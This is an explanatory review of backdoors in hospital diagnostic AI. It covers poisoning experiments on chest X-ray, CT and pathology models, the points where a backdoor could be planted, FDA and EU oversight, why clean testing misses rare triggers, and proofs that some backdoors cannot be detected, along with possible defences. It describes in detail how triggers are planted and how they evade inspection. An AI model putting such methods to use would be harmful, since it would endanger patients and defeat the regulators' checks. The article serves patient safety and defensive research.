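# Backdoors in AI diagnostic software used in hospitals: validation, regulation and patient safety

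## What a backdoor in a diagnostic model is and how such software reaches hospitals

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular feature, called the trigger. On every other input the model performs normally. Hospitals use machine-learning models to help read scans, find polyps during colonoscopy and interpret heart tracings. A backdoor in such a model could make it give an answer an attacker chose in advance.

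In a small experiment reported in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) trained a neural network to classify chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "normal" after tampering with 1% of the training images. Each tampered image was a pneumonia X-ray with a small bright square added and its label changed to "normal". Over five training runs, the network classified an average of 86.9% of ordinary test X-rays correctly, compared with 86.6% for a network trained on untouched images. But when the square was added to pneumonia X-rays from the test set, the network classified 98.9% of them as normal.

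The square is the trigger. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also serve other purposes, such as reducing a model's overall accuracy. Clean data are training or test cases with no trigger or other tampering, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on them (86.9% here). The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer (98.9%). Tamang counted only pneumonia films towards this rate, because the model should label a healthy film "normal" even without the trigger. If *f* is the model, *T(x)* is the image *x* with the trigger added and *t* is the attacker's answer, then *f(x)* is the right label for most clean images, while *f(T(x)) = t* for nearly all triggered ones.

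Diagnostic studies usually split accuracy into sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test classifies correctly, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it classifies correctly. Tamang's backdoor destroys sensitivity only on marked films, so a hospital would not detect it by testing the model on clean data.

The network learns the backdoor through ordinary training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels on the training images. About 47 of the 4,708 images carried the square, and all of them were labelled "normal", so the square was a more reliable sign of that label than anything visible in the lungs. The network learned to associate the square with "normal", and 47 images were too few to disturb what it learned from the rest.

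Tamang's set-up was a long way from a hospital product, because its images measure 28 by 28 pixels, too coarse for a radiologist to read. The backdoor was not always well hidden, either. With 10% of the images poisoned, average accuracy on clean images dropped to 75.6%, largely because one of the five runs went badly wrong. *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with a harder task, in which the model had to recognise several chest diseases. It measured performance by AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. With a trigger of three by three pixels, the model scored up to 1.00 on triggered images and up to 0.85 on clean ones.

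### What a backdoor is not

An attacker can also leave the model alone and alter the input. The altered input, which security researchers call an adversarial example, contains a small change calculated to make an honestly built model give a wrong answer. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that an adversarial example manipulates a particular input, whereas poisoning writes a false association into the model itself. In Tamang's control runs, the network trained on untouched images called only 2.9% of the marked pneumonia films normal, so the square had little effect by itself. It works when someone has prepared the model to respond to it, and after that anyone who can get the square onto a film can use the backdoor.

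In conventional computer security, a backdoor is a feature that secretly lets an outsider into a system, such as a hidden login or an undocumented password. It sits in program code, where a reviewer can in principle find the lines responsible. A model's backdoor is spread through its weights, which may number in the millions, and no single weight contains the rule "if there is a square, answer normal". It also does not give anyone access to the hospital's network. However, an intruder who gets in through a hidden login might swap the model for a tampered one.

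A backdoor is hardest to tell apart from a shortcut that a model has learned by accident. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns of "spurious learnings" in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for device makers. If patients from one demographic group were more often ill in the training data, a model may treat belonging to that group as a sign of disease. The risk is greater when data on different groups come from different hospitals.

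This shortcut works the same way as the bright square did, in that the network used a feature that was correlated with a label. But nobody planned this one, and it relies on something ordinary patients have, so testing on enough varied patients has a fair chance of exposing it. An attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary film contains, or one that looks like an accidental shortcut. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital network whose software misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider planted about 250 poisoned images among a million. The errors resemble known disparities in health care, and nobody suspects tampering for years. A pattern of wrong answers may therefore not be enough to tell whether anyone intended them.

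### Five points of entry

Tamang notes that in November 2025 the cybersecurity working group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations, named model poisoning as a threat to AI-enabled medical devices. These are medical devices that rely on a machine-learning model, including software sold on its own. An attacker could insert a backdoor into such a device at five points.

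1. Training data. Someone who supplies, collects or labels training cases slips in altered ones. The attackers in both chest X-ray experiments needed nothing more. Abtahi and colleagues point out that radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators already have this kind of access through their jobs. They put the number of poisoned samples needed at 100 to 500, however large the dataset. The research they cite for "however large" concerns language models, so its extension to medical images is an extrapolation. A crude attempt would also be open to discovery by hand: in Tamang's 1% runs, roughly one in 27 of the films labelled "normal" was really a marked pneumonia film.

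2. A pretrained model or an outside training service. A pretrained model is one that somebody else has trained on general data and that a developer then adapts to a task. If its supplier, or a firm that a developer pays to do the training, plants a backdoor, the developer may build on it unawares. Very large pretrained models, known as foundation models, have begun to enter this market. In IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, one of the landmark products is triage software from the company Aidoc, which the FDA cleared in 2026 and which uses a foundation model. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), another company announced that its foundation-model software for drafting radiology reports had won a status that brings priority review, though not permission to sell. A single compromised foundation model could sit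 underneath many installations. Abtahi and colleagues suggest 50 to 200 institutions in their hypothetical version.

3. An insider at the maker. An employee with access to the training code or the finished weights has no need to smuggle in data. That person could change labels in bulk, alter the training procedure or edit the model directly, and may also know which test cases the company will use. Abtahi and colleagues leave this out of their main analysis, which assumes an attacker who can touch data but not model code or training infrastructure.

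4. An update or retraining after authorisation. A model may change after a regulator has looked at it. The FDA allows some of this through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it authorises in advance and under which a maker may update a model without a new submission. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI-enabled devices cleared in 2025 had one. Retraining on fresh cases from hospitals reopens the training-data route once the original review is over. Abtahi and colleagues sketch such an attack on a pneumonia detector, with the poison arriving through a hospital's image archive, and estimate that detection would take 6 to 12 months. That figure comes from their modelling, and no one has observed it.

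5. Replacement of the model file or of the system that runs it. Here the maker's model is sound, and somebody substitutes another one on the hospital's server, in the maker's cloud or on the way between them. Alternatively, the intruder leaves the model in place and changes the software around it, so that a marked film never reaches the model or the answer changes on its way back. Strictly, that last variant is a compromised computer system and not a backdoored model, but the doctor would see the same wrong result. It requires no influence over training at all.

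### From the maker to the ward

The maker comes first and sees the most. It gathers images from hospitals or buys them, has clinicians label them, trains the model and tests it on cases kept out of training. It normally holds the training data, the weights and any provenance records, which document the origin and handling of data, code and model files. But a maker that starts from somebody else's pretrained model may never see the images used to train that model. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own patients' data and sends back only changes to the model, so the maker cannot inspect the training data.

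The maker then needs authorisation to market the device. The United States has three main routes. For a 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate need not contain any AI, provided that the new product raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate, and a device authorised this way can serve as a predicate for later ones. Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

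Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the FDA's public list of these devices, as updated on September 4, 2026. It held 1,614 authorisations, with decisions up to the end of June, and radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76.2%. There were 1,553 510(k) clearances, 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. Authorisations rose from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025. Because a new version of a product can have its own entry, Alshahrani counts only 1,195 distinct devices. Some of these use AI to sharpen a scanner's pictures rather than to diagnose. The FDA says that the list is incomplete, and an authorisation permits a device to be sold but doesn't show that it is used on patients.

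FDA reviewers mostly see descriptions of a model. In non-binding draft guidance, the agency asks makers to explain where their data came from, who labelled them and how the model's architecture and training work, in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent. A maker that used a pretrained model should name the dataset behind it and explain how it obtained the model. In the sections on data and model development, the agency asks makers to describe the training images but not to submit them. It also asks them to explain "model parameters", without making clear whether they should provide the actual weights or only say how many there are and how they fit together. Reviewers also receive test results, and the agency asks about any difference between the version tested and the one to be released.

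In the European Union, the maker of most diagnostic software applies to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the maker's technical documentation and quality system and issues a certificate, and the maker then puts the CE mark on the product. The notified body relies mainly on the maker's documents and seldom has direct access to the training set or the model's weights.

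A hospital considering a purchase sees much less than the regulator did. The FDA publishes a summary for each device, but Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the material it releases omits most of the information in the application. The hospital's other information comes from the maker's sales material and from answers to whatever questions the hospital thinks to ask. If the hospital tests the software on its own patients' films, it sees the outputs and can compare them with its radiologists' readings. Sometimes it may hardly notice that it is buying a model. Alshahrani found that 399 of the 1,614 authorisations were for imaging systems such as CT, MRI and ultrasound scanners, where the AI may be less visible to users than in stand-alone software.

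After the hospital buys the product, its IT staff connect it to the image archive so that the model receives new films and its results appear on the radiologist's screen. The model may run inside a scanner, on a server in the hospital or in a cloud that the maker rents. With a local server, the weights are stored in the hospital, often in an encrypted file. Staff with administrator rights can copy or replace that file (see point 5), but reading the weights would not tell them how the model will treat a marked film. With a cloud product, the hospital does not have the file, though the company that hosts it may. In either case, the radiologist sees only outputs, such as a coloured outline, a score or a case moved up the worklist.

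Updates reach hospitals the same way, usually without another purchase. The maker sees the new training data and weights, but the regulator sees a new submission only if the change requires one and no predetermined change control plan (PCCP) already covers it. Someone at the hospital has to install updates on a local server, whereas the maker can change a cloud-based model overnight, and the radiologist may notice only a new version number.

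## What testing on clean data can and cannot show

A manufacturer or hospital can estimate how often a model will be right on ordinary patients by testing it on films with known diagnoses.

Suppose the test set contains 2,000 chest X-rays, 400 of them from patients with pneumonia, and the software correctly flags 360 of the 400. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which patients were sampled, of about 87% to 93%. If the software also correctly clears 1,440 of the 1,600 healthy X-rays, its specificity is 90% too, with a tighter interval of roughly 88.5% to 91.5% because there are more healthy X-rays. These intervals apply to patients like those sampled, X-rayed on similar machines and with a similar mix of other illnesses. Similar results at several hospitals are some evidence that the software will work elsewhere, but the evidence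 is modest if there were only three or four hospitals, however many X-rays each sent.

### Why a rare trigger disappears in the average

Let *p* be the share of inputs that carry the trigger. Then:

total error = (1 − *p*) × clean error + *p* × triggered error

Suppose 1 in 100,000 films carries the backdoor's trigger, and the model gets 10% of clean films and every triggered film wrong. Its total error is 10.0009%, so the backdoor adds only 0.0009 percentage points. A test on 2,000 films measures the error to within about 1.3 percentage points either way, a margin more than a thousand times too wide to reveal the backdoor.

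The chance that none of the 2,000 test films contains the trigger is (1 − *p*)^2000, or about 98%, where *p* is the chance that any one film contains it. For a 95% chance of including at least one film with the trigger, the examiner would need about 300,000 films. The examiner would then have some 30,000 ordinary errors to look through, and no reason to pick out the one that the trigger caused.

In statistics, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of failures that a test did not find. If a model fails on a fraction *q* of films, the chance of getting through *n* films without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* films and no failures, an examiner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 2,000 films, the limit is 0.15%. Every diagnostic model makes some errors, but the rule also works for one particular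 kind of failure, such as missing a completely collapsed lung.

The rule holds only if future films come from the same source as the test films, in the same proportions. An attacker instead chooses which scan to have misread and puts the trigger on it, so *p* is 1 for that patient. Until then *p* may be zero everywhere, and no number of ordinary films would reveal the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that pays a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on cases it has held back, while Snoogle can sell customers a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval. Accuracy and security are separate questions, and the FDA's draft guidance covers them in separate sections.

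### Why an examiner cannot try every trigger

An examiner could make triggered films instead of waiting to find them. In Tamang's experiment, the trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in an image of 28 × 28. If each of the nine pixels is either black or white, the patch can have 2^9 = 512 patterns. It fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so there are 346,112 possible triggers. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second could try all of them on one film in under six minutes.

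Testing every possible trigger becomes impractical at more realistic image sizes. Many image networks take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, which is still coarse for an X-ray. With 256 shades of grey, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels can have 256^9 patterns and sit in 222 × 222 positions, which gives about 2 × 10^26 triggers. At a billion images a second, trying them all on a single film would take about seven billion years. This counts only square patches of one size, and a trigger can also be a faint texture over the whole picture or a slight warping of it.

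An examiner who has the model's weights can use trigger inversion to search for a small change that pushes images of every kind towards the same answer. If a surprisingly small change is enough, the examiner suspects a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Neural Cleanse, a well-known version of this method, is effective against patches but can miss triggers spread across the image. Formal verification tries to prove that no input of a specified kind can change the answer. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one family of these provers stalls on networks with billions of weights. Many diagnostic networks are much smaller, but the examiner would still have to specify which kinds of trigger to rule out.

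### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For years, researchers proposed methods for detecting backdoors, and others then designed backdoors to evade them. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether some backdoors could evade every possible method. In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this model from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. What they could prove depends on how much the examiner can see.

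A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from an examiner who can submit any inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside. The method uses digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The trainer adds a signature checker to the original model, and the checker treats every input as a message followed by a possible signature. On an X-ray, the signature could be changes to pixel values too small to see. An ordinary X-ray has no valid signature, so the system returns the original model's output. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides that output.

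To find even one input on which the two models differ, the examiner would have to forge a signature, however cleverly the test films were chosen. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on it. Triggered films from an earlier attack would not help an outsider make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The paper also shows that most natural versions of this backdoor survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method, so a developer who adapts a bought model cannot count on removing the backdoor that way.

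*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working backdoor of this kind for image classification. Checking the signatures took a lot of computation. The backdoor stays hidden only from people who cannot look inside the model.

That second limit is serious because an examiner with the weights could easily discover the signature checker, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed other backdoors for the case where the examiner has the weights, the architecture and the training data. Their proofs for these backdoors cover only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer between input and output.

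One kind uses random Fourier features. Its developer fills the first layer with random numbers, leaves them alone and trains only the output weights. The answer is the sign, plus or minus, of the sum

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

where *x* is the input, the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and the *w*ᵢ are trained. An attacker picks a secret vector *k* and draws the *g*ᵢ so that each product *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so the whole sum changes sign and the answer flips.

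The altered *g*ᵢ look like ordinary random numbers to an examiner. Telling the two apart means solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same lattice problems. The attacker can run exactly the agreed code on the agreed data and change only the random numbers, so complete records of data and code would not expose this backdoor unless the client could also verify where the random numbers came from.

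The other network has ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The attacker gives its random weights slightly more spread along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is known as the sparse PCA problem. The argument that this problem is hard relies on a conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden groups of connected points in random graphs.

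Both of these backdoors are easier to copy than the signature version. Someone who sees one film before and after the change can subtract one from the other, recover *k* and use it on any film. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that, in the Fourier version, an outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work at least as well as the attacker's. The key therefore gives its owner no special power, although the tampering is still undetectable.

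In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier version of the backdoor with standard numerical software, showing that an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models in weights or outputs. However, a handful of tests can't replace the proof of hardness, which they did not reproduce.

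### Attempts to reach deeper networks

Networks that read medical images usually have many layers, and developers train most or all of them. Three results from 2026 come closer to this setup.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that backdoors in a class of deep networks can be undetectable even to an examiner with unlimited computing power, because models with and without the backdoor come from nearly the same distribution. The conditions are restrictive. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. In the later layers, small changes to the input must produce small changes in the output, and large changes must produce large ones. Unlike the bright square on a pneumonia film, which changes the output, this backdoor lets an attacker change an input a lot while barely changing the output. Bogdanov and colleagues say an attacker could use this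 to create false negatives, but they tested it on pictures of ankle boots rather than medical images.

Choudhary and colleagues planted a faint signal in the final layers of pretrained image networks, including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and covered it with random noise. They proved that distinguishing the altered network from the same network with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. In their tests on everyday photographs, house numbers and traffic signs, accuracy on clean data fell by less than 1.5 percentage points for the transformer, but by up to 9.1 points for the ResNet. An examiner who knew how accurate the network should be could detect a nine-point loss by testing on clean data.

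Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison is with an artificial model, since honest developers do not normally finish by adding noise to the weights. Choudhary and colleagues had argued that this doesn't matter. Because the noise leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged (they matched on at least 97% of test images in every configuration), a fair detector has to pass the noisy version as clean, and must then pass the backdoored one too. This argument holds for a detector that must never reject a harmless model. The theorem does not prevent a cautious buyer from refusing any model whose weights show signs of added noise, though the buyer would then reject some harmless models.

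Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise and use medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. Their backdoor strengthens a direction that the network already uses to distinguish two classes, such as two types of blood cell. They conjecture, but say they have not proved, that an examiner without a clean copy of the network can't detect the change, because trained weights are full of structure and nobody knows exactly what the weights of a clean network should look like. In nine of the 16 pairs of classes they tested, their triggers also fooled the clean network more than half the time, which makes it harder to distinguish the backdoor from an adversarial example.

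### What a defender can still do

None of these proofs applies to an attacker who can only tamper with labelled training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that such poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related result about reconstructing the rule that decides whether an input counts as triggered. If the model learned this rule from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples, some triggered and some not, could learn it by running the same training.

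Kaneko's experiments used language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For a learnable rule with a secret key, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. For a rule designed to be unlearnable, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. These results are encouraging for an investigator who already has a collection of triggered films. A hospital checking new software has none, and the theorem provides no way to get them or to tell whether there is a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights or control the random numbers used in training.

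Another option is to check each film as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) treat this as a game in which the defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. Their method uses the model's outputs on other, randomly chosen inputs to predict its output on the suspect input, and raises the alarm if the actual output differs. A rare trigger helps the defender, because the backdoor has then almost certainly not altered the other outputs.

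The method is guaranteed to work efficiently only for types of model that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For general programs of reasonable size, there is a proof, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists. The game also requires the attacker to use a trigger picked at random, because hiding a backdoor would be too easy if attackers could choose their own trigger, as real attackers would.

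A defender might also remove a backdoor without ever finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has sabotaged one particular sum gains nothing, because the user never enters that sum directly.

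The trick needs a known relationship between the right answers to different questions. The paper proves that it works when the function that gives the right answers is close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Diagnosis has no known relationship of this kind. For example, adding two X-rays together does not add their diagnoses. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day help with real models.

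Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier suggested averaging the model's answers over several copies of an input with random noise added. This works only if the trigger is small compared with the noise. Too much noise makes the model less accurate, and in a scan it could hide the small abnormality the doctor is looking for. An attacker who knows the noise level can also choose a larger trigger.

### How far the theorems reach diagnostic networks

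A hospital testing software it has bought can normally only query it, and the theory is strongest for this kind of access. The signature result covers any model, including every diagnostic network on the market, so a hospital cannot rule out a backdoor by running images through the software, however many it uses and however well it chooses them. The same is true of a regulator that sees test results but does not examine the weights.

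The result shows that such a backdoor is possible, but it does not show how likely one is. The attacker must be someone who can change the model itself, for example an insider, a supplier of pretrained models or an intruder who replaces the model file. The attacker must also control exact pixel values in the image file, and resizing or compressing the image might destroy the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make the construction less fragile.

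None of these results establishes whether an examiner with the weights could find a backdoor in a diagnostic network trained in the usual way. The 2022 networks are too simple, Bogdanov and colleagues need an untrained first layer, Choudhary and colleagues compare against a noisy model, and Eggen and colleagues offer a conjecture. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues covered much more general networks with a technique that scrambles a program while preserving what it does. But Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as far from practical, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits. The proofs that assume the examiner has limited computing power describe how the difficulty grows with network size, but not how long it would take to examine a particular network with, say, 512 units in its last layer. Inspecting weights and training data is therefore still worthwhile, although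 a clean result would not prove that the model is safe.

### Accidental shortcuts are easier to expose

Clean tests are much better at catching shortcuts that a model has learned by accident, provided that some of the films come from hospitals that didn't supply the training data. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from different American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on films from outside hospitals than on new films from the hospitals where they had trained. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system a film came from, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, so the hospital was a useful clue to the diagnosis.

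In the error formula, this kind of shortcut has a large *p* because the hospital's marker is on most or all of its films. At another hospital, the marker is missing or looks different, so the model can no longer use it for nearly every patient, and a few hundred outside films may be enough to reveal the drop in accuracy. Outside data can also miss accidental shortcuts that depend on something unusual, such as a rarely used implant.

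Testing at more hospitals adds very little when the trigger is deliberately rare. If *p* were 1 in 100,000 at every hospital, a test using 2,000 films from each of ten hospitals would have about an 18% chance of including at least one triggered film. If the attacker chose a mark that no hospital uses, the chance would be zero.

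## Laboratory experiments that plant and search for backdoors in medical models

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that read chest X-rays, CT scans and tissue slides. In most of these experiments, they tampered with part of the training data, as Tamang did. In other experiments, researchers tested whether an examiner with access to the weights or the training data would find the backdoor. All the studies described here used research models, not devices on sale.

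### From black pixels to the scanner's raw data

In an early experiment, Nwadike and colleagues took 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases, and trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121. They added a few black pixels to 40% of the training images, far more than an attacker could expect to alter unnoticed. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the attacker's chosen disease a probability of at least 60% on a triggered image from a patient who did not have it. At the best point in training, a three-by-three-pixel trigger succeeded on 99.9% of images. But the control with clean data also scored 57% at its best point, so this measure overstates the attack's effect. The harm to real diagnoses is more informative. On triggered images, the backdoored model's AUROC for the diseases actually present was at most 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the control.

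Nwadike and colleagues also made heat maps of the regions that most influenced the model's answer. The maps centred on the lungs for ordinary films but shifted towards the black pixels for triggered ones. A radiologist might notice this shift, but only when looking at the map for a triggered film with the trigger in an odd place. The study did not test a trigger placed where a real abnormality might appear.

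In 2022, Feng and colleagues published FIBA, an attack that leaves no visible mark. Any image can be broken down into waves, from broad shading to fine detail. FIBA changes the strength of some of these waves, which spreads the trigger across the whole image. They tested it on skin lesion, kidney tumour and endoscopy images. Later researchers used FIBA as a baseline, with very uneven results.

One of those comparisons comes from a 2024 paper at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. A CT scanner measures X-rays passing through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a picture from the measurements. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues put the trigger into the raw measurements, before reconstruction. A mark in the raw data usually causes streaks and noise in the picture. When they added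 a plain square to the measurements, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time but visibly spoiled the scans. They therefore used a trigger computed to influence the diagnosis while disturbing the reconstruction as little as possible.

They used low-dose chest scans of 104 people with COVID-19 and 56 without, and a VGG model, an older type of image network. The backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, compared with 99.8% for a clean model, and an attack success rate of 98.4%. FIBA reached 92.1% to 99.6% on the same scans, depending on how they built its trigger.

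The near-perfect accuracy is a warning sign. Yang and colleagues split the data randomly by image, so slices from one patient could end up in both the training and test sets, which would make the test too easy. They also do not report what share of the training scans they poisoned. They argue that an attacker needs access only to the scanner, but their model had already been trained on poisoned scans, so an intruder at the scanner could only trigger an existing backdoor.

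### Backdoors in the prompts of foundation models

Some medical foundation models learn from images paired with text and classify a new image by finding the description that fits it best. Instead of retraining such a model for a task, a developer can learn a "prompt", a short string of numbers placed before each disease name. The prompt is small and easy to share. In 2024, Hanif and colleagues showed with an attack called BAPLe that a prompt can carry a backdoor without any change to the foundation model.

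In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues repeated the attack in November 2026 on four models, two for chest X-rays and two for tissue slides, with three datasets for each type of image. They trained each prompt on 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of the images, or about three in a two-class task. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. FIBA's rate was 17% to 73% in the same setting, probably because it uses a fixed trigger, whereas BAPLe adjusts the trigger and the prompt to each other during training.

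In eleven of the twelve combinations, clean accuracy with the backdoored prompt was at most about three percentage points lower than with a clean prompt. In the twelfth, it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, which a buyer might well notice. Some of these models were also far from clinical quality. Even with a clean prompt, one classified only 35% of films correctly on its hardest dataset.

Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker is either a dishonest company that trains the prompt for a customer or a stranger who posts a ready-made prompt online. Either one has much more control than a technician who slips altered films into an archive. The trigger is partly visible, because it combines noise too faint to see with a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in a corner of each image.

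Khan and colleagues then tested backdoored prompts made for one foundation model on another. Backdoors made for MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. How well backdoors transferred between the two tissue models depended on the dataset. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a suspect prompt is harmless just because it was made for a different model.

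They also tried to repair the prompts. Their method needs the suspect prompt and a small set of clean, labelled images. It trains a new prompt to give the right answers while differing as much as possible from the suspect one. With MedCLIP on COVID-19 films, this cut the attack success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%, whereas blurring, compressing or otherwise filtering the images never brought it below 52%. But in four of the twelve combinations, the backdoor still worked on more than half of the triggered images after the repair. The experiments did not test an attacker who knew about the repair and prepared for it.

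An attacker might alter a model without touching its training or its stored file. The security firm Eclypsium warned in October 2026 that tampering with the firmware and other low-level software of AI servers could alter a model while it runs (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

### When the maker plants the hidden function

Trained medical models are expensive to make and easy to copy, so *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that makers use a backdoor to prove ownership. The method applies to segmentation models, which outline a structure such as an organ or a polyp. The model gives every pixel a probability of belonging to that structure, and the software draws the outline around pixels above a threshold, for example 50%. When an image carries the owner's trigger, a marked model changes some of these probabilities slightly,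 such as by raising background pixels from 0 to 5%. No pixel crosses the threshold, so the outline stays the same. The owner can detect the change without access to the model's internals and use it to produce a QR code as evidence.

Yu and colleagues tested the mark on heart MRI, photographs of the retina, heart ultrasound and colonoscopy images, using five models and putting triggers in half of the images. Detection of the mark ranged from about 50% to 100%. They report rates consistently above 95% for the SAM model, but their results include 86% on retinal photographs and 77% on colonoscopy images when the trigger was a black edge. Clean colonoscopy images often have black edges, text and coloured patches, so they may resemble triggered ones.

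Yu and colleagues call the mark harmless, and for SAM the accuracy of the outlines fell by less than 1%. With another model, Trans-UNet, the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines of the heart fell from 90.8% to 87.3% with one type of trigger. The owner can read the mark only if the software outputs its probabilities. The authors defend this assumption by pointing out that clinics adjust the threshold for different tasks. But the mark can change the outline if it moves probabilities across the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 3%, for example, background raised to 5% would count as organ.

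By the definition used here, an ownership mark is a backdoor, even though its purpose is legitimate. There is a good case for telling the regulator about it, because an examiner who finds an undeclared hidden response cannot easily tell whether it protects the maker's property or endangers patients, and a dishonest employee could pass off a harmful backdoor as an ownership mark. The maker should also show that the mark does no harm at any threshold a clinic might use. The maker can disclose that the mark exists but keep the trigger confidential, since a thief who knows about the mark will try to remove it. Hospitals also need to know about the mark if they use the model's probabilities directly or if ordinary artefacts can set it off.

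### How many poisoned cases are enough?

The largest experiment on this question, by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The harmless backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

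The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained finished models further, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, continued training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages of a commercial model's training.

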